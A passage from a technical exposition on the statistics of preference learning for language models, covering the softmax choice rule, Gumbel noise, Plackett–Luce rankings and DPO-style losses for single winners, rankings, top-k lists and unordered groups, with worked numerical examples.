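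Nine responses form 502 sets of two or more. Without the assumption, describing choices from all of these sets takes 1,793 separate numbers, while under the softmax rule eight differences in reward are enough. The assumption also allows data from different sets to be pooled. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows that one can estimate how often i beats j from any sequence of sets containing both, by dividing i's wins by the combined wins of i and j. Under the assumption, this works whatever else was in the sets, but it fails if the other responses take votes disproportionately from i or j.

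Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences between texts violate IIA, mainly because one response can be a near-duplicate of another.

### The choice formula for a policy trained by DPO

Under DPO, w(y) is the choice weight, the exponential of the implicit reward. The softmax rule becomes

P(y | S; x) = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β / Σ_{z ∈ S} [π(z|x)/π_ref(z|x)]^β

The partition function cancels here too, because the softmax rule depends only on the ratios of the weights. The remaining sum runs over the few responses the annotator sees.

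The example's choice weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the formula predicts that annotators choosing from all three responses pick A with probability 4/7 (about 0.57), B with probability 2/7 (0.29) and C with probability 1/7 (0.14). Rescaling the policy's own probabilities would instead give 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11.

As with pairs, the confidence of the prediction depends on β. With the same two policies, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 would flatten the prediction to 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, while raising it to 1 would sharpen the prediction to 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

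The size of the set matters too. In the set of nine described earlier, A beats each of its eight rivals four times in five. It therefore has four times the weight of each, but the formula gives it a probability of only 4/(4 + 8), or one third. The pairwise probabilities alone allow anything from 0 to 4/5. The prediction of one third comes from IIA, and training on pairs does not test it.

### Gumbel noise and the alternatives to it

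A random utility model gives a psychological interpretation of the softmax rule. The annotator values each response at its reward plus random noise, and picks the response with the highest total. As with a ranking distribution, the noise can represent variation within one person or between people. To illustrate variation between people, Xu and colleagues use a model that suggests dinner recipes. Each recipe has a general appeal, and each diner adds a personal adjustment.

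Every random utility model without ties orders the responses by their noisy totals, so it produces a ranking distribution. Conversely, *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states that random utility can produce exactly the pairwise probabilities that mixtures of rankings can. Both groups of fifteen annotators therefore fit a random utility model, if the noise may be correlated across responses. To single out the softmax rule, one has to assume that the noise is independent across responses and has a particular shape.

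That shape is the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, for which the probability that the noise is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). Holman and Marley discovered the connection, and Yellott gives a short proof. Gumbel noise is −ln E, where E is a random waiting time with the standard exponential distribution. The total for response y is then ln w(y) − ln E, and it is highest for the response with the lowest value of E/w(y). But E/w(y) is itself an exponential waiting time, one that runs out at rate w(y). Choosing the best response has become a race, and the probability that y finishes first is

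∫₀^∞ w(y) · e^(−w(y)t) · Π_{z ≠ y} e^(−w(z)t) dt = w(y) / Σ_{z ∈ S} w(z)

The integral adds up, over all times t, the chance that y finishes at t while the other responses are still running. With rates of 4, 2 and 1, response A wins with probability 4/7.

Luce asked whether noise other than Gumbel would give the same choice probabilities. For pairs, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that this difference must follow the logistic distribution. Both Gumbel noise and Gumbel noise with its sign reversed meet this condition. Yellott also cites a distribution, constructed by Laha, that meets it and has no obvious relation to the Gumbel. Pairwise preferences therefore don't determine choices from larger sets, even when the noise terms are independent and identically distributed.

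With reversed Gumbel noise, the annotator in the example picks the response that finishes last in a race where A, B and C have rates of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Response A finishes before B with probability 1/3, before C with probability 1/5 and before both with probability 1/7. The probability that it finishes after both is therefore 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7, or 64/105. The pairwise probabilities are still 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, but the annotator chooses A from the three 61% of the time instead of 57%.

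Yellott's main theorem closes this gap by using choices from three responses. It covers models in which the annotator adds independent noise with the same distribution to each reward, and the probability of winning a pair rises continuously with the difference in reward. If such a model satisfies Luce's axiom for all sets drawn from three responses, the noise must be Gumbel, up to location and scale. The theorem needs independence because, for example, adding the same random amount to every reward changes the distribution of the noise without changing any choice.

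Before Luce, psychologists had mostly followed Thurstone, who in 1927 gave the noise a normal distribution. Luce found the two models' predictions for pairs virtually identical. If one sets normal noise to give A over B and B over C the usual probability of 2/3, it gives A over C a probability of 0.806, against 0.8 under the Bradley–Terry model. The choices from three differ a little more:

| Source of the choices | A | B | C |
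|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gumbel noise (softmax rule) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Independent normal noise | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Independent reversed Gumbel noise | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| First group of fifteen annotators | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Second group of fifteen annotators | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Changing the shape of the noise moves A's probability by at most four percentage points in these cases. The two groups of annotators, whose tastes are correlated across responses, move it by about ten points in either direction. In this example, a developer who applies the softmax rule risks a larger error by assuming independence than by assuming the Gumbel shape.

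Yellott offers a further argument for Gumbel noise. If someone choosing between one cup of coffee, one of tea and one of milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee should stay the same. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. If the noise has an upper limit, for example, the probability of choosing the drink with the highest reward approaches 1 as k grows. The argument applies only when every option has the same number of copies.

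A more recent reading comes from the statistics of survival times. In Cox's proportional hazards model, each patient has a hazard, the rate at which an event such as death occurs among those whom it has not yet reached. The hazards may rise and fall over time, but the ratio between any two patients' hazards stays constant. Given that an event strikes someone now, the probability that it strikes a particular patient is that patient's hazard divided by the total for everyone still at risk. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that this is the softmax rule under another name, and that using log [π/π_ref] as the score gives DPO. (The formula there omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

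The comparison shows that the race does not need an exponential clock, since any clock shared by all the responses would produce the same winners. However, Nagpal applies the hazards to utility and treats higher utility as better, whereas Cox's formula puts the item with the lowest value first. The formula therefore describes choosing the best response only if low values are good, as with the waiting time in the race. If utilities themselves had proportional hazards and annotators picked the highest, the result would be the reversed Gumbel model, which gives A a probability of 64/105. For pairs, the two interpretations give the same probabilities.

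Nagpal's practical warning still holds after this correction. The proportional hazards assumption rules out pairs of responses whose utility distributions cross, such as one response that some people love and others hate, and another that everybody finds acceptable. Nagpal expects models built on the assumption to misjudge preferences on polarising subjects.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

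The softmax rule extends the pairwise probabilities learned in training to larger sets, and those probabilities may be wrong. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) prove in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* that no amount of data will recover some preferences through the Bradley–Terry loss. This limit also applies to DPO. In those cases, Pukdee and colleagues found, training produces the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

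Those weights can decide the prediction for a set. Take the crowd in which the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common. Its members choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3, and from all three they choose each response a third of the time. Suppose a developer collects comparisons of A with B and of B with C in equal numbers, and varies only the number of comparisons between A and C. With unlimited data, the fit gives:

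| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted A over B | Fitted A over C | Predicted choice from three (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A quarter as many | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| True values | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

With equal numbers, the fitted model is wrong about every pair and right about the set. With no comparisons between A and C, it fits every recorded pair exactly and is wrong about both the missing pair and the set. The records in that case have the same frequencies as records from the running example, so a perfect fit gives the developer no warning. (Which response should win when preferences run in a circle is a question for choice rules of a different kind.)

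In one situation, the step from pairs to sets needs no assumption about human choice. Pukdee and colleagues show that any pairwise probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from two independent sources, one for winners and one for losers. When these sources are a strong and a weak model, as in the previous section, the fitted weight of a response is proportional to its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one.

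Suppose a shuffled set contains one response from the strong model and several from the weak model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y is the strong model's response is proportional to the strong model's probability of writing y times the weak model's probability of writing all the others. Dividing by the weak model's probability of writing the whole set gives the fitted weight of y, so the softmax rule is exact for a set of any size. With weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the probability that the strong model wrote A is 4/7.

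## Rankings built by repeated choice, and whether they are coherent

The softmax rule gives the probability that an annotator picks each response as the best of a set. Annotators often rank the other responses too, as those for InstructGPT did, but the rule alone does not give the probability of a full ranking. The usual extension treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, and repeats this with the rest until only one is left.

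### The Plackett–Luce model

Suppose each of these choices follows the softmax rule, and earlier picks affect later ones only by taking responses out of the set. The probability of a complete ranking, with y₁ first and y_K last, is then a product of choice probabilities:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K | x) = Π_{k=1}^{K} [ w(y_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} w(y_j) ]

Here w(y) is the choice weight, which under DPO is [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β. This is the Plackett–Luce model. Luce proposed ranking by repeated choice in 1959, and R. L. Plackett later published the same distribution. With two responses, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

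Rafailov and colleagues derive this version of DPO in an appendix. The partition function cancels at every step, as it does for a single choice. (Their text describes the choice probabilities as proportional to the reward, but their formula uses the exponential of the reward. It has to, since rewards can be negative, as C's implicit reward is in the example.)

With choice weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the annotator puts A first with probability 4/7 and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3, so the ranking ABC has probability 8/21. The other five work the same way:

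| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | In 105ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| ACB | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| BAC | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| BCA | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| CAB | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 | 10 |
| CBA | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 | 5 |

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that sorting the items by weight always gives the most probable ranking. Here that ranking, ABC, has a probability of only 38%, so a developer who sorts responses by implicit reward should expect most annotators to disagree with at least part of the result. With the same two policies, the probability of ABC would be 61% at a β of 1 and 20% at a β of 0.1, the latter hardly more than the one in six expected from guessing.

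Multiplying only the first k factors gives the probability of an ordered top k. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) describes both full and top-k rankings as successive winners drawn without replacement.

### Testing the table for coherence

If the model is coherent, the six rankings must reproduce the probabilities already given for pairs and for the best of three. A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, which total 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 of the 105 parts, or 2/3. B ranks above C in ABC, BAC and BCA, which also total 70 parts. A ranks above C in ABC, ACB and BAC, which total 84 parts, or 4/5. The first-place totals for A, B and C are 60, 30 and 15 parts, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. These all match the Bradley–Terry and softmax predictions.

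Repeated choice does not guarantee this agreement. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, prove that the probabilities of the rankings add up to one whatever choice rule the annotator applies at each step, but the pairwise totals can still differ from the annotator's pairwise choice probabilities. For example, the annotators with reversed Gumbel noise in the previous section have the usual pairwise preferences, and choose A, B and C from the three with probabilities 64/105, 30/105 and 11/105. If they ranked by repeated choice, A would come above B whenever they picked A first, and two times in three when they picked C first. The probability of ranking A above B would be 64/105 + (11/105 × 2/3), or about 0.679, whereas the same annotators choose A from the pair with probability 0.667.

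The calculation also shows what agreement requires. Let p be the probability of choosing A from {A, B}. Under repeated choice, A ranks above B with probability P(A from ABC) + P(C from ABC) · p. Setting this equal to p and solving gives

p = P(A from ABC) / [ P(A from ABC) + P(B from ABC) ]

This is Luce's choice axiom. The same argument extends to larger sets by removing one response at a time. So if rankings are modelled as repeated choice, only the softmax rule gives coherent predictions for every set (again setting aside probabilities of zero and one). Sorting the responses by a single draw of noisy totals is always coherent, but Ragain and Ugander note that with noise other than Gumbel, it generally produces different rankings from repeated choice.

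The softmax rule passes the test for any number of responses. This follows from the race in the previous section, where each response y finishes at rate w(y). Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so when the winner finishes, the time each of the others still needs has the same distribution as at the start. The others therefore begin a fresh race at their old rates, and its winner follows the softmax rule for the remaining responses. Repeating the argument shows that the whole finishing order follows the Plackett–Luce model. Equivalently, sorting responses by reward plus independent Gumbel noise gives the same distribution of rankings as repeated choice.

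In any smaller choice set S, which response finishes first depends only on the waiting times of the responses in S, so y finishes first with the same probability that the softmax rule gives to choosing y from S. This is also the total Plackett–Luce probability of the rankings that put y above the rest of S. The softmax and Plackett–Luce probabilities therefore agree for every choice set. According to Ragain and Ugander, Luce gave the theorem for pairs along with his proposal.

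### Deleting a response

If a response is deleted from every ranking, the rankings of the rest still follow the Plackett–Luce model with the same weights.

An urn example shows why. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) describes the softmax rule as a choice from everything available, given that the choice falls in the set on offer. Suppose someone draws balls with replacement from an urn containing four marked A, two marked B and one marked C, and writes down each letter the first time it appears. The order follows the table above, because ignoring letters already written down amounts to choosing from those that remain. If they also ignored every C ball, the order of A and B would stay the same.

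With a fourth response D, of weight 1, four rankings reduce to ABC when D is deleted:

| Ranking with D | Probability |
|---|---|
| DABC | 1/21 |
| ADBC | 1/12 |
| ABDC | 1/8 |
| ABCD | 1/8 |
| Total | 8/21 |

The total is the probability of ABC in the original table. Another process with the same property is a list in which each item moves to the front when somebody uses it. If people use the items independently, in proportion to fixed weights, the order of the list follows the Plackett–Luce distribution in the long run, as Ragain and Ugander explain. Of any two items, the one used more recently is nearer the front, regardless of how often people use the others.

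Because of this property, a developer can drop a response from a ranking of nine and still use the order of the other eight, provided the decision to drop it does not depend on where the annotator placed it. If the developer always drops the last response, the remaining rankings no longer follow the Plackett–Luce distribution with the original weights.

### Picking the worst

Some annotation tasks ask for the worst response, alone or together with the best. One simple but questionable way to predict these answers is to invert the weights. If A, B and C have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, applying the softmax rule to the inverted weights gives them probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of being picked as the worst.

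For pairs this is correct, because the worse of two responses is the one that was not chosen. For three responses it conflicts with the rankings. C comes last in ABC and BAC, which have a total probability of 64/105, or 0.61, whereas inverted weights predict 0.57. A comes last with probability 11/105, or 0.10, whereas inverted weights predict 0.14. No other ranking distribution can match both the best-pick and worst-pick predictions, because the probabilities for pairs and for the best of three determine the probability that A comes last. The last of the Block–Marschak polynomials for A in the previous section gives it as 1 − 2/3 − 4/5 + 4/7, which is 11/105. A developer who used the softmax rule for best picks and its inverse for worst picks would therefore make incoherent predictions.

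The cause is an asymmetry in repeated choice. Annotators who rank C first prefer A to B by 10 to 5, the usual two to one, but those who rank C last prefer A by only 40 to 24, or five to three. If an annotator puts B first, C avoids last place only if the annotator then chooses it over A, which is less likely than choosing it over B. Rankings that begin with B are therefore more likely to end with C than rankings that begin with A.

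One can also build a ranking from the bottom, by removing the worst response, then the worst of those left, and so on. Ragain and Ugander call this repeated elimination. With inverted weights, it gives ABC and CBA the same probabilities as before, but swaps those of ACB and BAC, and those of BCA and CAB. The pairwise probabilities do not change, but the probability that A comes first rises to 64/105. Reversed Gumbel noise produces this same distribution of rankings. The distribution is coherent in its own right, and DPO trained on pairs cannot distinguish it from the Plackett–Luce distribution.

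No other choice of elimination weights would remove the difference. To give A, B and C the same chances of coming last as in the Plackett–Luce table, the weights would have to be in the ratio 11 : 30 : 64. Once C was out, B would be eliminated next with probability 30/41, or about 0.73, but in the table that probability is 5/8, or 0.625.

Luce found in 1959 that, with three or more items, repeated selection and repeated elimination under the softmax rule agree only if every ranking is equally likely. Ragain and Ugander describe the result as simple but widely considered surprising. In 1968, Marley developed a reversible ranking model in which the annotator may pick the best or the worst item at each step (Colonius, 2020, *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*). Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, then asked whether, for random utility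 models in general, sorting the noisy totals upwards gives the same family of rankings as sorting them downwards. It does for independent normal noise with equal variances, which is symmetrical, but not for Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on one side.

The size of the error in practice depends on how a developer uses the worst picks. Suppose annotators' rankings follow the table, and a developer fits inverted softmax weights to a large number of worst picks from {A, B, C}. The fit reproduces those picks exactly but implies that A beats B with probability 0.73 instead of 0.67, and that A beats C with probability 0.85 instead of 0.80. The correct formula for the probability that y comes last in S adds and subtracts softmax probabilities:

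P(y last in S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S∖{y}} (−1)^{|T|} · w(y) / [ w(y) + Σ_{z∈T} w(z) ]

For C this is 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 64/105. With nine responses the sum has 256 terms, which a computer evaluates easily. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) covers best picks, worst picks and the two together, under both the softmax model and its reverse.

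Developers make a less obvious error when they keep only the top and bottom responses of a ranking and train on them as an ordinary pair. In the table, the rankings with A best and C worst have 40 parts, and the reverse has 5. The odds among these records are therefore 8 to 1 in favour of A, although annotators who compare A and C directly prefer A by only 4 to 1. For A and B the odds are 10 to 3 instead of 2 to 1, and for B and C they are 12 to 5. Weights of 40 : 12 : 5 for A, B and C fit all three exactly. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits the selected pairs perfectly while exaggerating every difference in reward, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

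Records of best and worst picks are harder to test for coherence than records of best picks alone. Colonius presented a proof in 2020 that a version of the Block–Marschak conditions is sufficient for coherence, but Doignon showed in 2023 that it is not sufficient for four or more responses. Colonius (2024), in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*, reports this correction and constructs a distribution over rankings for four responses.

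Reading a ranking in the wrong direction has similar consequences. Ragain and Ugander report that the documentation for a widely used set of sushi rankings originally gave the order backwards. Anyone who fitted the Plackett–Luce model before the correction was actually fitting the elimination model to the true preferences, so they used the wrong family of distributions and identified the wrong sushi as the favourite.

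### Multiplying the pairwise probabilities

Another way to build a ranking distribution starts from the pairs. The ranking ABC implies that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so one might multiply the three probabilities: 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 16/45. The products for all six rankings add up to only 37/45, and dividing each by that total gives a proper distribution. Babington Smith proposed the construction for arbitrary pairwise probabilities, and Mallows, in 1957, simplified it by taking them from the Bradley–Terry model. (The better-known Mallows model simplifies it further, by giving every pair the same probability of agreeing with a reference order.)

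The result is a legitimate ranking distribution, but it no longer has the pairwise probabilities from which it was built:

| | Plackett–Luce | Repeated elimination | Product of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ACB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BAC | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| BCA | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| CAB | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CBA | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| A above B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
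| A above C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| A first | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| C last | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

A now ranks above B with probability 26/37 instead of 2/3, and comes first with probability 24/37 instead of 4/7. The missing 8/45 explains the difference. Multiplying the probabilities treats the three comparisons as independent, as if an annotator judged each pair without remembering the others, so her choices would sometimes form a cycle. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the reverse cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45. Neither cycle is a ranking, so renormalising discards both.

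With the circles included, A beats B in 30 of 45 parts and B beats A in 15. Removing the circles takes 4 parts from each side, which leaves 26 against 11 and raises A's odds from 2 to about 2.4. Subtracting the same amount from both sides always raises the favourite's odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two circles are always equally likely, because the log-odds around a cycle add up to zero. With three responses, the construction therefore exaggerates every pairwise preference that is not a tie.

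The distortion can become severe in larger sets. If nine responses are equally good, 36 independent comparisons produce a consistent order about once in 190,000 attempts. Ragain and Ugander prove, by comparing extreme cases, that the total probability of all consistent orders also varies with the weights. For three responses, the total is 3/4 if they are equally good and 1 if the better response always wins. A developer who fits the model by maximum likelihood must therefore recompute the total throughout training, whereas the Plackett–Luce probabilities always add up to one.

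The product gives the exact distribution of rankings under one procedure, in which annotators judge every pair independently and the developer discards each set of judgements that contains a circle. Reversing every ranking and inverting the weights leaves each pairwise factor unchanged, so picking the worst response first makes no difference.

Splitting rankings into pairs for training, as the InstructGPT team did, keeps each pair at its correct Plackett–Luce frequency. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for rewards linear in known features, the fitted reward converges to the true one. The summed loss for one ranking is the negative logarithm of the product of its pairwise probabilities before renormalising, and the same error arises only if someone reads that product as the probability of the ranking.

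### Coherent predictions and real rankings

DPO's standard extension is coherent in most of the senses a developer might want. Its predictions for pairs, the best of any set, an ordered top k and a complete ranking all follow from one Plackett–Luce distribution, and the model keeps the same form when a response is deleted. Its predictions of the worst response are also coherent if one computes them from the rankings, but not if one uses the inverted softmax rule.

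The coherence of the model's predictions does not depend on how annotators behave. Before training, every choice weight is 1, so the model gives each of the six rankings a probability of one sixth. These predictions are as coherent as any made after training.

The groups of fifteen annotators in the previous section are coherent too, since each consists of people with definite rankings, but the Plackett–Luce model describes neither group. The model implies that among annotators who rank C first, A should lead B by the usual two to one. In the first group, all three annotators who rank C first put A second. In the second, nobody ranks C first, which the model rules out. A developer with complete rankings can look for such departures, but they would not show up in pairwise data from either group.

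The departures are easy to find in rankings from other fields. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) mentions "widespread dissatisfaction" with the independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's derivation. Ragain and Ugander tested the Plackett–Luce model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They fitted it to part of the data and scored it by the average negative log-probability it gave to the rest. Guessing would score 15.10, the logarithm of the number of possible orders. The Plackett–Luce model scored 14.24, and a model in which an item's appeal depends on what else is in the set scored 13.47. The difference of 0.77 means the second model gave the typical unseen ranking about twice the probability. The gap was the same for ballots in one Irish election, with scores of 8.36 and 7.59.

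The sushi rankings also fitted repeated elimination slightly better than repeated selection. This is weak evidence about how people form rankings, but it suggests that modelling them from the top down is not always better.

These results come from choices of food and candidates, and judgements of written responses could differ. The richer models predicted which item people ranked first about as well as Plackett–Luce did, and most of their advantage came from predicting the lower places. If the same holds for responses, the softmax rule may predict a single pick reasonably well even where the full Plackett–Luce ranking fits poorly.

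## Training on one winner, a partial ranking or a group

The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to any feedback an annotator might give, whether a single pick, the first few places of a ranking, a complete ranking, or an unordered set of good responses. The negative logarithm of that probability is a training loss. Writing each choice weight as [π/π_ref]^β makes it a loss on the policy, with no separate reward model. Tang and Feng treat pairs, single picks and ordered top-k lists this way, as one maximum-likelihood problem.

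### One winner

Suppose the annotator sees the set S and picks y*. The loss is

L = −log [ w(y*) / Σ_{z ∈ S} w(z) ]

The record contains the responses and the winner but doesn't rank the losers. With two responses, the loss for such a record is the ordinary DPO loss. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, derives the loss by keeping only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce product, with one good response against n rejected ones. Recommender-system researchers call this loss S-DPO (softmax DPO).

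A training step raises log π(y*|x) with weight β · (1 − P(y*|S)) and lowers log π(z|x) for each loser z with weight β · P(z|S), where P is the probability predicted by the current policy. In the running example, the trained policy predicts that annotators will pick A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If an annotator picks B, the step pushes B up with weight 5/7, A down with weight 4/7 and C down with weight 1/7, all times β. A gets most of the downward push because it had the highest predicted probability of winning. If annotators do pick the responses with these probabilities, the pushes cancel on average. A, for instance, gets an upward push of 3/7 the four times in seven that it wins and a downward push of 4/7 the three times in seven that it loses.

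A developer could instead record B's win as two pairs, B over A and B over C, and apply the DPO loss to each. The pairs have weights of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, so together they push B up with weight 1, A down with 2/3 and C down with 1/3. These pushes also cancel on average if annotators follow the softmax rule, but they are larger and grow with the number of responses. At the start of training, the one-winner loss pushes the winner of nine responses up with weight 8/9, while eight separate pairs push it up with a total weight of 4. In a mixed dataset, the prompts with the most responses would dominate unless the developer rescaled the loss.

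If a reward model has scored every response, the developer can replace the single winner with a target probability for each response, using a softmax over the scores. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) calls this method InfoNCA and shows that its gradient weights each response by its target probability minus its predicted probability. Averaging the one-winner loss over many annotators has the same effect, with each response's target being the share of annotators who picked it.

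The one-winner loss has beaten DPO on single pairs in some tests and lost to it in others. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, trained small Qwen language models to recommend items, starting every preference method from the same reference model. They measured NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for relevant items near the top of the first five. On books, the one-winner loss raised the score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 0.039 to 0.076. Gupta and colleagues trained chat models and tried a variant with one good response against the rest. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Mistral 7B's win rate was 15.2% after one-winner training and 16.6% after DPO, while Llama 3 8B's was 17.3% after one-winner training and 16.9% after DPO.

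One plausible reason for the difference is how many rejected responses are available. A recommender can draw any number of rejected items from the catalogue, and a single random one carries little information. A chat dataset has only a few responses per prompt, and the usual DPO pair already contains the best and worst of them.

### Full rankings

For a complete ranking, with y₁ first and y_K last, the loss in the appendix by Rafailov and colleagues is

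L = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log [ w(y_k) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} w(y_j) ]

This is the one-winner loss applied to the whole set, then to the responses left after removing the winner, and so on. The last place needs no term because only one response remains.

For a ranking, the push on each response is the sum of its pushes from every stage. If the annotator ranks the responses B, A, C, the first stage is the same as for a single pick of B. The second stage is a choice of A over C, to which the model gave probability 4/5, so it adds only 1/5 to A's push and subtracts 1/5 from C's. If she ranks them B, C, A, the second stage is a choice of C over A, to which the model gave probability 1/5, so it adds 4/5 to C's push and subtracts 4/5 from A's. The table leaves out the common factor β.

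| Record | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is the best of three | One winner | −0.57 | +0.71 | −0.14 |
| B is the best of three | Two pairs | −0.67 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| B, A, C | Full ranking | −0.37 | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| B, A, C | Three pairs | −0.47 | +1.00 | −0.53 |
| B, C, A | Full ranking | −1.37 | +0.71 | +0.66 |

In the last row, C comes second and gets almost as large an upward push as the winner, while the push on A is the largest in the table. Ranking the lower places carelessly can therefore change the policy more than the choice of winner does. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this risk by treating the recorded ranking of a given list as uncertain, whereas earlier robust methods mostly allowed for errors in pairs.

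*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the full-ranking loss outside chat, to generated chains of video captions in which each caption should be preferred to all the later ones. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) combines ranked records with penalties other than the KL divergence.

### The first few places

One kind of partial ranking orders only the top k responses. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that models for search and recommendation should learn this kind of ranking, because users look only at the first few results and feedback on the rest is unreliable. Their loss keeps the first k terms of the full-ranking loss. When k = 1, it is the one-winner loss, which reduces to DPO if there are only two responses.

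Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with the same weight as C, and an annotator picks B first and A second. The shorter loss, which leaves out the order of C and D, gives B a push of +0.75, A a push of −0.17, and C and D a push of −0.29 each. If she also had to rank C and D and put C first, the full-ranking loss would add 0.5 to C's push and subtract 0.5 from D's. The model gives C and D equal weight, so her order may be little more than chance, yet it would make C's push positive. Such random choices average out with enough data, but they add noise in a small dataset.

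Cai and colleagues compared the losses on film and book recommendation and on product search. The table gives NDCG@5.

| Training records | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) | Shopping Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (DPO) | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.736 |
| One winner (S-DPO) | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Full ranking | 0.723 | 0.688 | 0.736 |
| Top k | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.748 |

The top-k method leads on all three by a small margin. On MovieLens it put the right film first 55.8% of the time, against 54.7% for full rankings. Every hit rate reported for that dataset is a multiple of 1/95, which suggests that the test set had 95 cases and the lead was one case. The gain may come partly from two things the method does besides shortening the loss. It sets k separately for each query, by counting the candidates that the reference model scores above a threshold, and it trains on queries with small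 k before those with large k.

According to a theorem in the same paper, the best policy under the top-k loss orders the first k places correctly more often than the best policy under the one-winner loss. The formula for one-winner training is based on the assumption that this training teaches nothing about the order of the losers. That assumption is false if annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model, which is also a premise of the theorem. If annotators pick A, B and C as the winner with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, one can infer from the picks alone that B has twice the weight of C. The real advantage of a top-k record is that it carries more information, so a developer needs fewer records.

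The theorem's definition of a correct order also requires the policy's own probabilities to follow that order. This suits a recommender that sorts items by probability, but it doesn't measure how well the policy predicts choices. The trained policy in the running example would fail this test even though it predicts the annotators' choices exactly, because it produces A and B equally often.

### Groups with no order inside them

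Sometimes the record is only a division into good and bad. A reader gives five stars to several books, or an annotator accepts A and B and rejects C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of this last record is the total for the rankings ABC and BAC, which is 64/105, or 0.61. In general one has to add up every possible order of the good responses:

P(good above bad) = Σ_{orders of the good} Π_{t=1}^{k} w(y_t) / [ w_bad + w(y_t) + … + w(y_k) ]

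Here k is the number of good responses and w_bad is the combined weight of the bad ones, whose order doesn't affect the loss. Ten good responses can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Zhu, Steck and colleagues give an equivalent sum with 2^k terms, or 1,024 for ten responses, but they judge the exact loss infeasible even for moderate k.

The race from the earlier sections suggests a cheaper route. All the good responses must finish before the first bad one does, and the time of that first bad finish is itself exponential, with rate w_bad. Averaging over it gives

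P(good above bad) = ∫₀¹ Π_{y good} ( 1 − u^{w(y)/w_bad} ) du

For A and B against C, the integrand is (1 − u⁴)(1 − u²), and the integral is again 64/105. The computation needed to approximate a one-dimensional integral like this numerically grows only in proportion to k, so the exact loss may be more practical than the paper suggests.

Mult-DPO replaces the exact probability with a simpler one. Imagine k independent draws from the whole set, with replacement, in proportion to the choice weights. The method uses the probability that every good response comes up exactly once:

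k! · Π_{y good} w(y) / W

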